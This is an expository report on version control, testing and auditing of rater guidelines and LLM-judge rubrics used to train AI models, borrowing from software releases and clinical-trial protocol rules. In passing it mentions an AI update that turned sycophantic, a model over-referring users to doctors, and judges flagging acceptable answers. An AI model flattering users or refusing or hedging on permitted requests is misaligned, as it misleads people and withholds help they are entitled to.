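Existing software tests usually have one right answer, but a guideline edit is often meant to change some labels. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) also treats defining a regression as an open problem when outputs vary between runs. As a partial solution, the edit's author can mark in advance which labels should change. The reviewer then looks at those that changed unexpectedly and those that should have changed but didn't. How many mismatches are too many is a statistical question, covered later.

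Google reruns its tests on exactly what it is about to release, because a release can combine changes that never existed together. For guidelines, that means testing the translation and training slides that raters will see, as well as the original guidelines.

Even good tests miss problems, so Google first runs a new version on a small part of its traffic, called the canary, and compares it with the rest. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles and gets 5% of the traffic, so it causes errors in 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05). Similarly, if a guideline edit makes a fifth of the labels made under it wrong, giving it first to raters who do 5% of the work limits the errors to 1% of all labels.

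Unlike a failed web request, a bad label stays in the dataset, so labels from the trial should stay out of training until someone has judged the result. Google advises running one canary at a time and warns against comparing before with after, since other things change too. Some raters should therefore keep using the old text during the trial, though they may still hear about the new rule in a shared chat. Assigning whole teams to one version or the other reduces that risk, but any existing difference between the teams then gets mixed up with the effect of the edit.

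### A change record for a rule on medical advice

The invented record below borrows the fields for justification, the expected effect of doing nothing, and the back-out plan from NIST's sample change request. It adds fields for the exact wording, the datasets, and the test results, which a record of a guideline change needs but the sample form doesn't list separately.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
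| Request | GC-118, March 2, 2026 |
| Old text, rule 7, edition 4.2.0 | "Prefer answers that advise the user to see a doctor." |
| New text, rule 7, edition 5.0.0 | "Prefer answers that advise the user to see a doctor if the question concerns a prescription drug or a serious symptom. Otherwise, treat such advice as padding." |
| Reason | Users complain that the model sends them to a doctor for paper cuts |
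| If nothing changes | More complaints; users may start to ignore the advice when it matters |
| Author | R. Patel, owner of the guidelines |
| Reviewer | Dr. K. Lund, physician, outside the guidelines team |
| Datasets affected | MED-07: 18,400 comparisons made under 4.2.0, of which 2,300 on minor injuries and colds need new labels. MED-08: new comparisons under 5.0.0 |
| Other texts affected | Spanish translation, training slides, LLM judge's rubric |
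| Test results | 200 frozen comparisons, three raters each. 36 of the 40 labels that should change did. 4 of the 160 that should stay the same changed, 2 of them on over-the-counter painkillers |
| Reviewer's note | "Acceptable. No prescription drug involved." |
| Trial | 5% of tasks, March 16 to 20, labels tagged 5.0.0-trial.1 |
| Approval | Head of medical content: trial on March 12, full release on March 23 |
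| In force | Vendor A on March 24, vendor B on March 27 |
| Back-out plan | Reissue the old wording as 6.0.0, set aside labels tagged 5.0.0, restart training from the model copy saved on March 23 |

The edition gets a new major number because some old labels are now wrong. If the team reverses the edit, it issues the restored text as 6.0.0 rather than 4.2.0, so that labels made before the edit and after the reversal don't carry the same tag.

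Each label also needs its own record. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for medical imaging data, has fields for the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date, the time spent, and the reviewer's verdict. None of these fields records the version of the instructions, so a guideline team would have to add one that does.

### From a strange answer back to the edit

In August 2026, a user who drinks heavily every day asks the model how much acetaminophen is safe for a headache. The model gives the standard daily maximum and nothing else. Heavy drinking raises the risk of liver damage from this drug, so the model should have advised the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist. An investigator could trace the omission as follows.

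1. The conversation log gives the system prompt and the model's build number. The investigator repeats the question without the prompt and gets a similar answer, which points to training.
2. The build's record names the reward model. It scores the answer 0.7 points higher without the advice to see a doctor than with it. The previous reward model preferred the advice.
3. The reward model's record lists MED-07 and MED-08. Together they hold 200 comparisons on over-the-counter painkillers in which only one answer recommended a doctor. Raters preferred that answer in 66 of them.
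4. Sorted by version tag, the labels favor the advice in 34 of 40 comparisons under 4.2.0 and in 32 of 160 under 5.0.0.
5. The log shows that 5.0.0 contained a single edit, GC-118. Its test results include the two painkiller comparisons that changed, and Dr. Lund's note accepting them.

In software, Google makes the first link possible by having each program able to display its build date, revision number and build identifier, which lead to a record of how Google built it.

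Without version tags, the search would stop at step 4. A result of 66 in 200 would look like ordinary disagreement with a two-to-one majority, and the investigator might conclude that raters dislike being told to see a doctor. The investigator could use the dates on the labels instead, but only if someone had recorded the day each vendor switched. If the log gave only the product's name, the search would stop at step 1, since several builds may have run under that name. Without the reviewer's note, the investigator could still complete the search but couldn't tell whether the team had overlooked the painkillers or knowingly accepted the change.

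The audit trail identifies a likely cause but doesn't prove it. To test it, the team could relabel the painkiller comparisons under corrected guideline wording, retrain the reward model and see whether its preference reverses.

If 5.0.0 had contained a dozen edits, the tag alone would not have singled out rule 7. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that annotators record which rules apply to each item and leave the label to a separate table. They write this as two functions:

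$$h: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{G}), \qquad r: \mathcal{G} \to \mathcal{C}$$

The annotator supplies $h$, which assigns each item in $\mathcal{X}$ a set of rules from the guidelines $\mathcal{G}$. The researchers supply $r$, which turns each rule into a label from the set $\mathcal{C}$. If only $r$ changes, a program can recompute every label. If a rule's wording changes, people need to recheck the items under that rule and any others the new wording might cover.

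The method is slow. Ruggeri and colleagues had one pair of annotators label 200 news sentences as subjective or objective in the usual way, while another pair recorded which of 12 rules applied. A batch of 100 took about 60 minutes the usual way and 150 minutes with rules. The extra 90 minutes is longer than it takes to relabel the whole batch once, so recording rules saves time only if the guidelines change at least twice in ways that would otherwise require relabeling everything. The annotators also agreed less on the exact rules than on the resulting labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 and 0.39 in the two batches, compared with 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels.

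*DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model itself to name the dataset behind an answer when a special marker precedes the prompt. It can identify only whole datasets, so in the example it might point to MED-08 but not to rule 7. A team that used it would benefit from keeping a separate dataset for each edition.

### Where guidelines differ from software

Google expects two people who build the same revision on different machines to get identical results. To repair an old release, it rebuilds that revision and adds only the fixes it has chosen. The nearest equivalent for a model is to restart from the copy saved on March 23 and repeat the later training without the bad labels. By August, that means repeating about five months of training, and the model may still come out slightly different. OpenAI had a similar problem when it found the source of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5. Holding new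 labels back until the trial is over takes much less work, but delays them by a few weeks.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls a prompt that a team can't roll back "a live wire". By that standard, the term also applies to any guideline used for training, because a team can't roll that back either.

A compiled program normally comes from one revision of its source, but a dataset can hold labels made under many editions of a guideline. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) says that after a late change to the guideline, a team has to correct all its earlier labels. The team behind *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of outcomes reported in clinical trials, had labeled 500 abstracts when three updates produced version 2 of its guidelines, and it revised the labels for all 500.

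Few developers could afford that after every edit to a large preference dataset. In the medical example, the team relabels only the 2,300 comparisons it expects to be affected, so it misses the ones about painkillers. Throwing out the old labels costs less, but Greene rates discarding flawed data as "unacceptable" because it can introduce bias. If the team dropped every comparison on minor injuries, the reward model would learn nothing about them until new labels arrived.

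Merging everything into one corrected corpus can also lose the annotators' separate labels. For *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from research on prion diseases, two annotators agreed on a single final version after several rounds. The researchers list how the rules changed. For example, "brain" did not count as an anatomical location at first. But they didn't preserve each annotator's version of the training data, so they couldn't compare the two sets of labels for that data. Keeping the old labels beside the corrected ones avoids this problem and requires little more than extra storage.

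The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance in software too, where one wrong character can stop a program. Software errors often cause visible failures, but raters carry on working under a faulty rule. Suppose someone replaces "or" with "and" in the new rule 7, so that advice to see a doctor earns credit only if the question concerns a prescription drug *and* a serious symptom. If a user with chest pain takes no medication, an answer would now be rated higher if it didn't advise seeing a doctor. That one-word edit could do far more harm than rewriting the whole chapter on bullet points.

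The remedy is to test every edit, however small. With 200 comparisons, three raters and two minutes per label, a test takes 20 hours of paid work. At the pace TransPerfect reported, 70 updates a year, testing would take 1,400 hours a year. NIST lets organizations exempt some kinds of change in advance, and a team could reasonably exempt spelling corrections in guidelines for human raters. It has less reason to exempt them for an LLM judge, since the test is cheap and even a seemingly harmless rearrangement can change verdicts.

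Version control also doesn't record changes made outside the document, such as when a team leader tells raters on a call to ignore rule 7 for vitamins. Vendors' rewrites can also go unrecorded. One expert interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said, "Clients often provide guidelines, but we frequently revise them to improve efficiency."

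Tseng and colleagues recommend keeping a written record of chat answers and writing a summary after every spoken discussion. The owner could review those records under a rule like NIST's for emergency changes, which lets staff act at once but requires the board to review the change as soon as it practically can. A team leader's answer would stand provisionally until the owner either adds it to the guidelines under a new number or withdraws it. These reviews would take up the owner's time every day, and raters may have to redo work when the owner disagrees.

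The records are easier to keep if questions and answers are stored in the labeling tool. Greene gives this the top grade and rates a shared spreadsheet, which Mercor suggests, as "poor" because it separates the question from the item. Building the feature costs money, and Greene also expects vendors to pay annotators for the time they spend on questions.

No tool will capture what raters tell each other privately. A developer can look for signs of it by giving the same items to different teams and checking whether one team departs from the others on a single rule. This means paying for the same labels more than once, and it will not reveal a convention that all the teams share.

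## What can be taken from clinical-trial protocols?

Drug trials offer a stricter model than software does for changing written instructions while people are working from them. Software teams can usually undo a bad release, but trial researchers often can't undo a bad instruction, because a patient may already have taken the wrong dose.

A trial protocol is a document, written before the first patient enrolls, that states what the researchers want to find out. It also sets out who may take part, what treatment participants get, what the researchers will measure and when, and how they will analyze the results. Doctors at many hospitals work from the same text, much as raters at several vendors work from one set of guidelines.

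Changing a trial's protocol midway can endanger patients. If a company testing a blood pressure drug at 10 mg a day doubles the dose halfway through, later patients face a risk that nobody may have assessed and that they may not have agreed to.

A midway change can also bias the result. Suppose the protocol makes blood pressure after 12 weeks the main outcome. The drug has no effect on it, but patients report fewer headaches in week 8. If the researchers now make headaches the main outcome, they may well be reporting luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to affect any one outcome. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding is

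$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

An AI developer takes the same kind of risk by trying several rubrics after seeing two models' answers and keeping the one that favors the new model. The chance of a false win is lower if the rubrics are similar, because they will mostly agree, but each additional rubric still raises it.

### Raising a dose under US rules

Section 312.30 of the US drug regulations (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) governs protocol changes. Under this section, a company that wants to double the dose in a large Phase 3 trial would proceed as follows.

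1. **Decide whether the change needs an amendment.** In Phase 2 and 3 trials, it does if it significantly affects patients' safety, the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study. The rule lists examples, including any increase in dose, the dropping of a control group and the dropping of a safety test.
2. **Write the amendment.** It carries the heading "Protocol Amendment: Change in Protocol", briefly describes the change, and gives the date and number of the submission that contained the protocol. The company numbers all its submissions in sequence from 000, so a reader can follow the chain back.
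3. **Submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get approval from the ethics board.** The company may do these in either order. In the US the board is called an institutional review board.
4. **Start using the new dose.** The company doesn't have to wait for the FDA to approve the amendment. If it wants the agency's comments, it has to ask specific questions.

The rule has an exception for emergencies. If patients on the drug start fainting, the company can cut the dose at once and notify the FDA and the board afterwards. The exception covers only changes meant to remove an apparent immediate hazard to patients, so a company can't use it to raise the dose of a drug that looks weak.

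A guideline team that adopts an emergency procedure like NIST's could copy that limit. Suspending a rule that rewards answers for omitting a dangerous drug interaction would qualify. An exception for anything "urgent" would let people skip review whenever a launch was near.

The US rule encourages companies that expect several changes within a short period to put them in a single submission. This would be a poor fit for annotation guidelines. It saves paperwork, but the effects of bundled changes are hard to tell apart afterwards, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

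### The European rule and the international guideline

*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) defines a "substantial modification" as any change after authorization that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. A similar definition, based on a change's likely consequences, would suit guidelines.

In the EU, a company must wait for approval before making a substantial modification to a trial. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, when the change affects the scientific part of a trial that runs in several countries, the authorities have 6 days to check that the application is complete, 38 to assess it and 5 to announce the decision. The total is 49 days if nothing is missing and nobody has questions, but a request for more information can add 31 more.

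The UK uses nearly the same definition. According to the Health Research Authority's *Update to amendment terminology*, the company must also say whether the change concerns the ethics committee, the medicines regulator or both, so that the right body reviews it. Guideline teams could use a similar declaration if they split approval by subject, as Coyne's three accounts suggest.

Regulators in many countries also follow a common guideline for good clinical practice, ICH E6. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the current revision. Its main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on newer trial designs and data sources takes effect in January 2027. Under the guideline, nobody may change a protocol without the ethics board's documented approval, except to address immediate hazards or, where local rules allow, to make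 purely logistical or administrative changes. Boards can review minor changes by a faster procedure. They must give the reasons for their decisions in writing and explain how to appeal.

The exception for logistics would need care in a labeling project. A new phone number for the help desk is harmless, but if a vendor cuts the time allowed per task from five minutes to two, raters may stop checking facts and start preferring whichever answer sounds confident, even though the text of the guidelines hasn't changed.

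ICH E6 also has a useful change log. The entry for October 24, 2025 records typographical corrections to references in sections 1.2.5 and 3.16.4. Because the entry names the sections, a reader can quickly check whether the corrections were only typographical, which was impossible with Google's "minor changes throughout".

### What must an electronic audit trail preserve?

The ICH E6 glossary, in the Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 glossary*, describes an audit trail as records that "allow reconstruction of the course of events". The US FDA's rules for electronic records, known as Part 11, are more specific. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the organization must keep the trail at least as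 long as the record. Only authorized people may alter records.

For example, if a nurse enters a patient's blood pressure as 150 and corrects it to 130 the next day, an inspector must be able to see both numbers and the time of each entry. If the system replaced 150 with 130, nobody could tell whether someone had corrected a typing error or removed an inconvenient reading.

By this standard, many records of guideline changes would fall short. A change log that the editor types by hand isn't computer-generated. A shared document keeps its history only as long as nobody deletes the file or copies the text into a new one. In Git, the most widely used version control system, users can set the author and date of a saved version themselves and can rewrite the history unless the server blocks this. A team that relies on Git should therefore have the server log each change as it arrives and refuse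 to overwrite earlier versions.

Companies have had since 1997 to comply with the audit trail clause, but Buta, writing on the iSpeak blog, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the drug industry. Buta complains that many teams log who changed what, add a timestamp and consider the job done, while neglecting the words "secure" and "shall not obscure". This is one practitioner's view, and Buta gives no figures to support it.

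Part 11's audit trail clause does not require anyone to say *why* they made a change. The rules differ on this point:

| Rule or guideline | What changes | Is a reason required? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 312.30 | Protocol | No, only a brief description and a reference to the earlier submission |
| EU regulation | Protocol, if the modification is substantial | Yes, along with the consequences for participants and data |
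| US Part 11, audit trail clause | Electronic records | No |
| ICH E6(R3) | Trial data | Where appropriate |
| CONSORT, a reporting standard that many medical journals endorse | Outcomes, as reported in the published article | Yes |

The entry on trial data comes from *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, a summary of the guideline. Practice can be stricter than the rule. For example, the University of California, San Francisco tells its researchers in *Protocol Amendments* to include the rationale in a US amendment, even though section 312.30 doesn't list one.

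The European version is the best model for guidelines because it requires a statement of a change's consequences as well as the reason for it. Anyone with the labels can test a prediction such as "Raters will prefer shorter answers on vaccines, and nothing else will change," but they can't test a description such as "Clarified the rule on vaccines" because it includes no expected effect.

### How often do trials change their protocols?

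The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, has tracked protocol amendments for years. In *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices*, Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected data on 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and research contractors. They found that 76% of protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in the Center's 2015 study, and that the mean number of amendments had risen from 2.1 to 3.3. These means probably leave out protocols that never changed, since 2,188 amendments across all 950 protocols would average only 2.3. Cole and Thurmond (2026) still cite these figures in *Navigating Protocol Amendments* as evidence of the scale of the problem.

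An amendment took an average of 260 days from when someone saw the need for it to the last ethics board's approval. For 215 of those days, sites in the same trial used different versions of the protocol. Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023), an article by the Center's director, explains that some sites go on recruiting under the old version while others pause. The Phase III trials in the sample averaged 120 sites in 14 countries. Anyone analyzing such a trial has to know which protocol version applied to each patient. A version tag on each label would likewise record which version of the annotation guidelines applied to it.

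A 260-day process would be unworkable for rater guidelines. If they were updated every 5.2 days, as at TransPerfect, about 50 edits would be waiting at any time.

The best-known cost figures are older and come from only 52 protocols at seven companies. *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016) reports that the median direct cost of a substantial amendment was $141,000 in Phase II and $535,000 in Phase III. Trials with an amendment also took about three months longer than those without. The amendments may not have caused all of that delay, because complicated trials are slower anyway and also change more often. In the Center's later data, amended protocols had nearly 25% more endpoints, the measurements by which a trial judges a treatment.

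Some of the expense is avoidable. In the 2015 study, companies rated 23% of their amendments as completely avoidable and 22% as somewhat avoidable. These often resulted from design flaws or instructions that nobody could carry out. In the newer study, companies rated 77% as unavoidable. Companies rated their own amendments in both studies, so it is hard to say whether protocols improved or the ratings became more generous. About a quarter of the newer amendments came before the first patient's first visit, which industry insiders blame partly on haste.

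The drug company Eli Lilly tries to catch such problems earlier by having patients and hospital staff act out a trial before approving the protocol. Guideline writers can test a draft far more cheaply, with half a dozen raters and 20 difficult items.

### The COMPare project

Amendment procedures help only if people follow them and report what they changed. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked this for every trial published in five leading medical journals between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, which lets researchers change a trial's outcomes but requires the published report to disclose "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons".

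For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for the outcomes planned before the start, in the protocol if a suitable one was public and otherwise in a trial registry. The researcher compared them with the published article, a second person checked the work, and a senior member of the team then repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours. The team found that:

- The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works.
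- They reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes.
- They contained 365 new outcomes that the authors hadn't declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only 13.7% of all new outcomes.
- In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the discrepancies called for a correction.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of those 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

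The team counted a missing minor measurement as a discrepancy just as it counted a swapped main outcome, and did not judge whether the changes affected the findings, so the 87% figure is not the share of trials that reached a wrong conclusion. Some evidence suggests that switching outcomes can affect findings. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of the effect of switching, which favored statistically significant results in half of the trials.

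The editors' replies are as relevant to guidelines as the counts. The *New England Journal* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol, but this had taken trained researchers up to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". That misses the complaint, because the team objected only to undisclosed changes.

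Some researchers defended their articles by pointing to another document. In a companion paper on these replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe a trial whose registry entries and protocol, all with similar dates, contained several conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes. With enough versions, almost any result will match one of them. A labeling project could have the same problem if its guidelines, training slides and chat answers disagree and nobody has said which one to follow.

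Protocols and registries made outcome switching detectable but didn't prevent it. The journals had endorsed a standard without enforcing it, and outsiders had to compare the published results with the protocols and registry entries. A developer with a perfect archive of its guidelines would likewise need someone whose job is to compare the archive with what raters did and what the company reported.

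### Training raters and checking for drift

ICH E6 also requires the people who carry out a protocol to have education, training and experience suited to their tasks, and Part 11 has a similar rule for people who use electronic record systems.

Training matters most where an outcome depends on someone's judgment, as when a clinician rates the severity of a patient's depression. Sponsors of these trials commonly have raters score the same recorded interviews before they see any patients, and compare their scores with those of experts. Repeating the exercise later can reveal *rater drift*, a gradual change in how someone applies a scale whose wording has stayed the same. If a rater scores a recording at 18 points in January and 22 in June, the difference can't be due to a change in the patient.

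Raters' labels can drift while the guideline's version tag stays the same, which complicates the audit trail. Suppose raters slowly become stricter about flattery between January and June, and a new rule against flattery takes effect in July. Someone who compares July's labels with January's will credit the new rule with a change that had mostly happened already. Mixing a few dozen old items into raters' normal work each month would show the trend before the edit. The items need replacing occasionally, since raters may start to recognize them.

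### Approving changes in advance

Amendments take months partly because review starts only after someone proposes a change. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can review some changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to market a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

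The current edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The FDA's names for them appear below, next to an invented example of a plan for changing the rule on when an answer should advise seeing a doctor.

| Part | What it contains for a device | Invented plan for a guideline |
|---|---|---|
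| Description of Modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer plans | Add up to ten named over-the-counter drugs to the cases in which the advice earns credit |
| Modification Protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release them | A physician proposes each drug. Raters label 50 new comparisons about it and the 200 frozen ones. The drug is added if at least 45 new labels favor the advice and no more than 6 frozen labels change |
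| Impact Assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Benefit: fewer missing warnings. Risk: the model grows cautious about all drugs. Safeguard: a monthly check of answers about colds and paper cuts |

Deleting the rule would fall outside this plan and need a full review. Device manufacturers face a similar boundary. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

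A plan that permitted "improvements to the guidelines" would not limit edits, because every edit would qualify. The FDA recommends a limited number of modifications, and FDA Law Blog (2025) adds that each should be described specifically enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate it. The manufacturer should also state whether it will make a change manually or automatically, when it will do so, and how many of the devices already in use will receive the change. The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance includes a section on tracing each planned change to the method for testing it. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

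Such a plan would have suited Apple's list of sensitive topics, because the company could foresee that it would add topics, though not which ones. If it had written down in 2024 what makes a topic sensitive, who decides, and how much an added topic may shift raters' labels, anyone with access to the plan could have checked whether vaccines and elections met the criteria in March 2025. Other edits, such as a rule about goblins, respond to surprises, and no plan from early 2025 would have included them.

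### Where the comparison breaks down

Several of these practices need little adaptation because they don't depend on patients or a regulator. A guideline team can sort edits by their likely consequences and review the serious ones more thoroughly, commit in advance to how it will test routine changes, and record which guideline version applied to each label.

The ethics board is harder to reproduce. ICH E6 recommends at least five members, including one from outside the medical sciences and one from outside the institution, and it allows only members independent of the investigator and the sponsor to vote. Applied literally to guidelines, that rule would bar all of the developer's employees from voting, so a company's internal safety committee doesn't meet this standard, though it may do useful work.

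Boards also protect identifiable people who have agreed to take part. When a protocol changes, researchers may have to ask for their consent again, and in the Tufts Center's data, companies did so with two-thirds of the active participants in amended trials. The people most exposed to a guideline edit are the model's future users, whom nobody can ask individually. An outside panel could represent them on a few important rules, such as how a model discusses elections, though it could hardly approve 70 updates a year. Such a panel would resemble the independent body that Coyne's authority account calls for.

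Researchers also fix a trial's hypothesis at the start, whereas training a model is exploratory. Guideline writers often discover what they want only after reading hundreds of answers, as OpenAI's researchers did with InstructGPT. If they had to freeze the text on the first day, they would be stuck with their mistakes, including any rule that accidentally rewards hedging.

US drug rules leave more room for changes early in testing. In Phase 1, when a few dozen people first receive a drug, a protocol change requires an amendment only if it significantly affects safety. From Phase 2 on, changes that significantly affect the study's scope or scientific quality also require one. A developer could make a similar distinction between collecting training labels and running the final evaluation before a release. Guidelines for training labels may change often as long as the labels carry version tags,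 but the evaluation rubric should stay fixed once anyone has seen results.

If the final rubric then proves faulty, the developer can still correct it openly. Goldacre and colleagues, for example, added two outcomes that weren't in their own study's original protocol and said so in the article. A developer who corrects a rubric this late should report the new model's results under both versions and explain the correction.

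## How can the effect of a guideline change be measured?

A developer can measure the effect of an edit at several points, from the labels to the finished model. Later measurements are closer to what users will see, but they cost more and make it harder to tell which change caused a result.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an LLM judge on the same items under both rubrics | A few dollars per thousand items | How people would read the new text |
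| Parallel labeling: have people label the same items under both guidelines | Dozens of hours of paid work | Rare topics; any effect on the model |
| Train a small model on each set of labels | Thousands of labels per version and several training runs | Effects that appear only in a larger model or in combination with other training signals |
| Run behavior tests on the full model | Training the full model first | Which of many changes caused a result; anything the tests don't cover |

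*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of how to monitor LLM judges, puts the price of one call to a strong judge at $0.00156, so judging 1,000 items under two rubrics costs about $3. A person who takes two minutes per label needs 33 hours to label the same items once. The statistics are the same in both cases, and parallel labeling is easier to start with.

### One thousand items labeled twice

Suppose a developer edits its guideline on risky requests. Each item is a request with two answers, one that helps and one that refuses, and a rater marks the better one. Raters label 1,000 items under the old text and again under the new text, with these invented results:

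| | New text: refusal is better | New text: helpful answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| **Old text: refusal is better** | 185 | 15 |
| **Old text: helpful answer is better** | 45 | 755 |

The labels differ on 60 items, 45 of which moved toward refusal and 15 away from it. The *flip rate*, the share of items whose label differs between the two labelings, is therefore 6%. Another sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% interval is

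$$0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}}$$

or about 4.5% to 7.5%.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether the flips lean in one direction. It ignores the 940 items that kept their label. If the edit favored neither answer, the 60 flips should split roughly evenly. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(45 - 15)^2}{60} = \frac{900}{60} = 15$$

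A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001), so the new text almost certainly coincided with a move toward refusal.

A team needs both figures, because if the flips had split 30 to 30, McNemar's statistic would be zero and refusals would win as often as before, but the reward model would still train on 60 different labels. Neither figure shows whether the flips are improvements, so someone has to read them, which takes about two hours for 60 items. That person should also check which raters made them, because a single rater who misunderstood the new text could account for most of the 45.

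### The same guidelines applied twice

Some of those 60 labels would have changed without any edit, because raters don't always give the same item the same label twice. To find out how many, the team needs a control in which raters label the same items twice under the same guidelines.

Researchers have repeated annotation tasks to check the quality of their data. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), crowd workers relabeled 500 pairs of arguments a few months later, with the same task and at least seven annotators per pair each time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. That is fairly consistent, but if a project counts 4 and 5 as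 a pass, a move from 4 to 3 still changes the label.

For the guideline on risky requests, the team could take 2,000 items already labeled under the old text and split them into two halves at random. Raters then relabel one half under the new text, as in the example above, and the other half under the old text. Different raters should handle the two halves, because someone who has just learned the new rule can't easily set it aside. The team should assign the raters at random too. Any other change since the first labeling, such as raters growing stricter with experience, then affects both halves.

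If 40 of the 1,000 control items flip, 21 toward refusal and 19 away from it, the edit accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 6% flip rate, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.9 points. The evidence for a shift toward refusal is stronger. Refusals increase by a net 30 items under the new text and 2 in the control, a difference of 2.8 points with an interval of roughly 1 to 5.

A control also helps a reviewer decide how many unexpected changes are too many. In the invented change record on medical advice, 4 labels changed out of the 160 that should have stayed the same. If 4% of labels change even without an edit, about 6 such changes are normal, and 12 or more would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The edit passed easily by that standard, even though two of the four changes concerned over-the-counter painkillers, the subject on which the model later gave bad advice.

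### A large change in a small topic

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items on risky requests are about doses of medicine. Sorting the flips by topic might give this result:

| Topic | Items | Flips toward refusal | Flips away from refusal | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of medicine | 40 | 24 | 0 | 60% |
| Everything else | 960 | 21 | 15 | 3.75% |
| All items | 1,000 | 45 | 15 | 6% |

Outside medicine, the flip rate is about the same as in the control, and McNemar's statistic is only 1 (p ≈ 0.32). Nearly all of the effect is in medicine, where raters reversed most of their verdicts. A team that looked only at the overall rate might think the edit was mild and approve it.

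Li found the same problem when monitoring a simulated product. A mild drop in quality on only one topic never set off an alarm based on pooled data from all topics, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop with the same amount of checking.

Rare topics need samples of their own. If none of $n$ items flips, the highest true flip rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves

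$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

which is close to $3/n$. No flips in 300 items therefore still allows a true rate of about 1%. A topic that makes up 1% of all requests will supply only about 10 items in a random sample of 1,000, and no flips among 10 allows a true rate of 26%.

Production teams face this limit too. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool revised 21 LLM judges that look for faults in its products' answers. Each judge had to flag a set of severe failures, and every judge flagged all of its cases. A perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5% for the judge with only 12 cases, and as low as 95.4% for the one with 79.

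A random sample would need about 30,000 items to include 300 on a topic that makes up 1% of use. It takes much less work to draw 300 items from that topic deliberately and then weight each topic by its share of real use when calculating the overall rate.

Even 300 items may be too few to detect a moderate effect, because some labels will flip even without a guideline change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flipped labels from 4% to 10% in one topic, a team needs about 280 items under the new text and another 280 in the control. Checking many topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 topics, using a significance threshold of 0.1% for each instead of the usual 5% keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but the team will miss more real effects.

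Teams commonly rerun a significance test every time a new result arrives, which can produce false alarms. When Li tested this practice, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on assistant answers in which nothing had changed. A guideline team should therefore fix the number of items in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking, such as Li's, which gave false alarms in about 3% of those runs.

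### Rerunning an LLM judge

An LLM judge can score the same stored answers under both rubrics within minutes. The team should use the same judge model and settings each time and run the old rubric twice as a control.

The measurement also needs to compare individual items, since averages can hide most of the change. Li gave a judge a stricter prompt that told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" on a scale from 0 to 4. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average verbosity score across 1,498 answers from AI assistants changed by only 0.025, yet just 71% of the answers kept the same score. For correctness, the average fell by 0.12 and only 55% of scores stayed the same. Some of these score changes may come from the judge's ordinary inconsistency, so the control matters here too.

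MagicSchool changed its rubrics because its judges were flagging far too many answers. The edits included instructions to pass anything that was a matter of opinion and to ignore a single local fault. Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new judges on 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases and on 570 invented cases with an obvious severe fault. The old judge for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the difficult cases. The new one flagged 0.12% and still caught all 29 of its severe cases.

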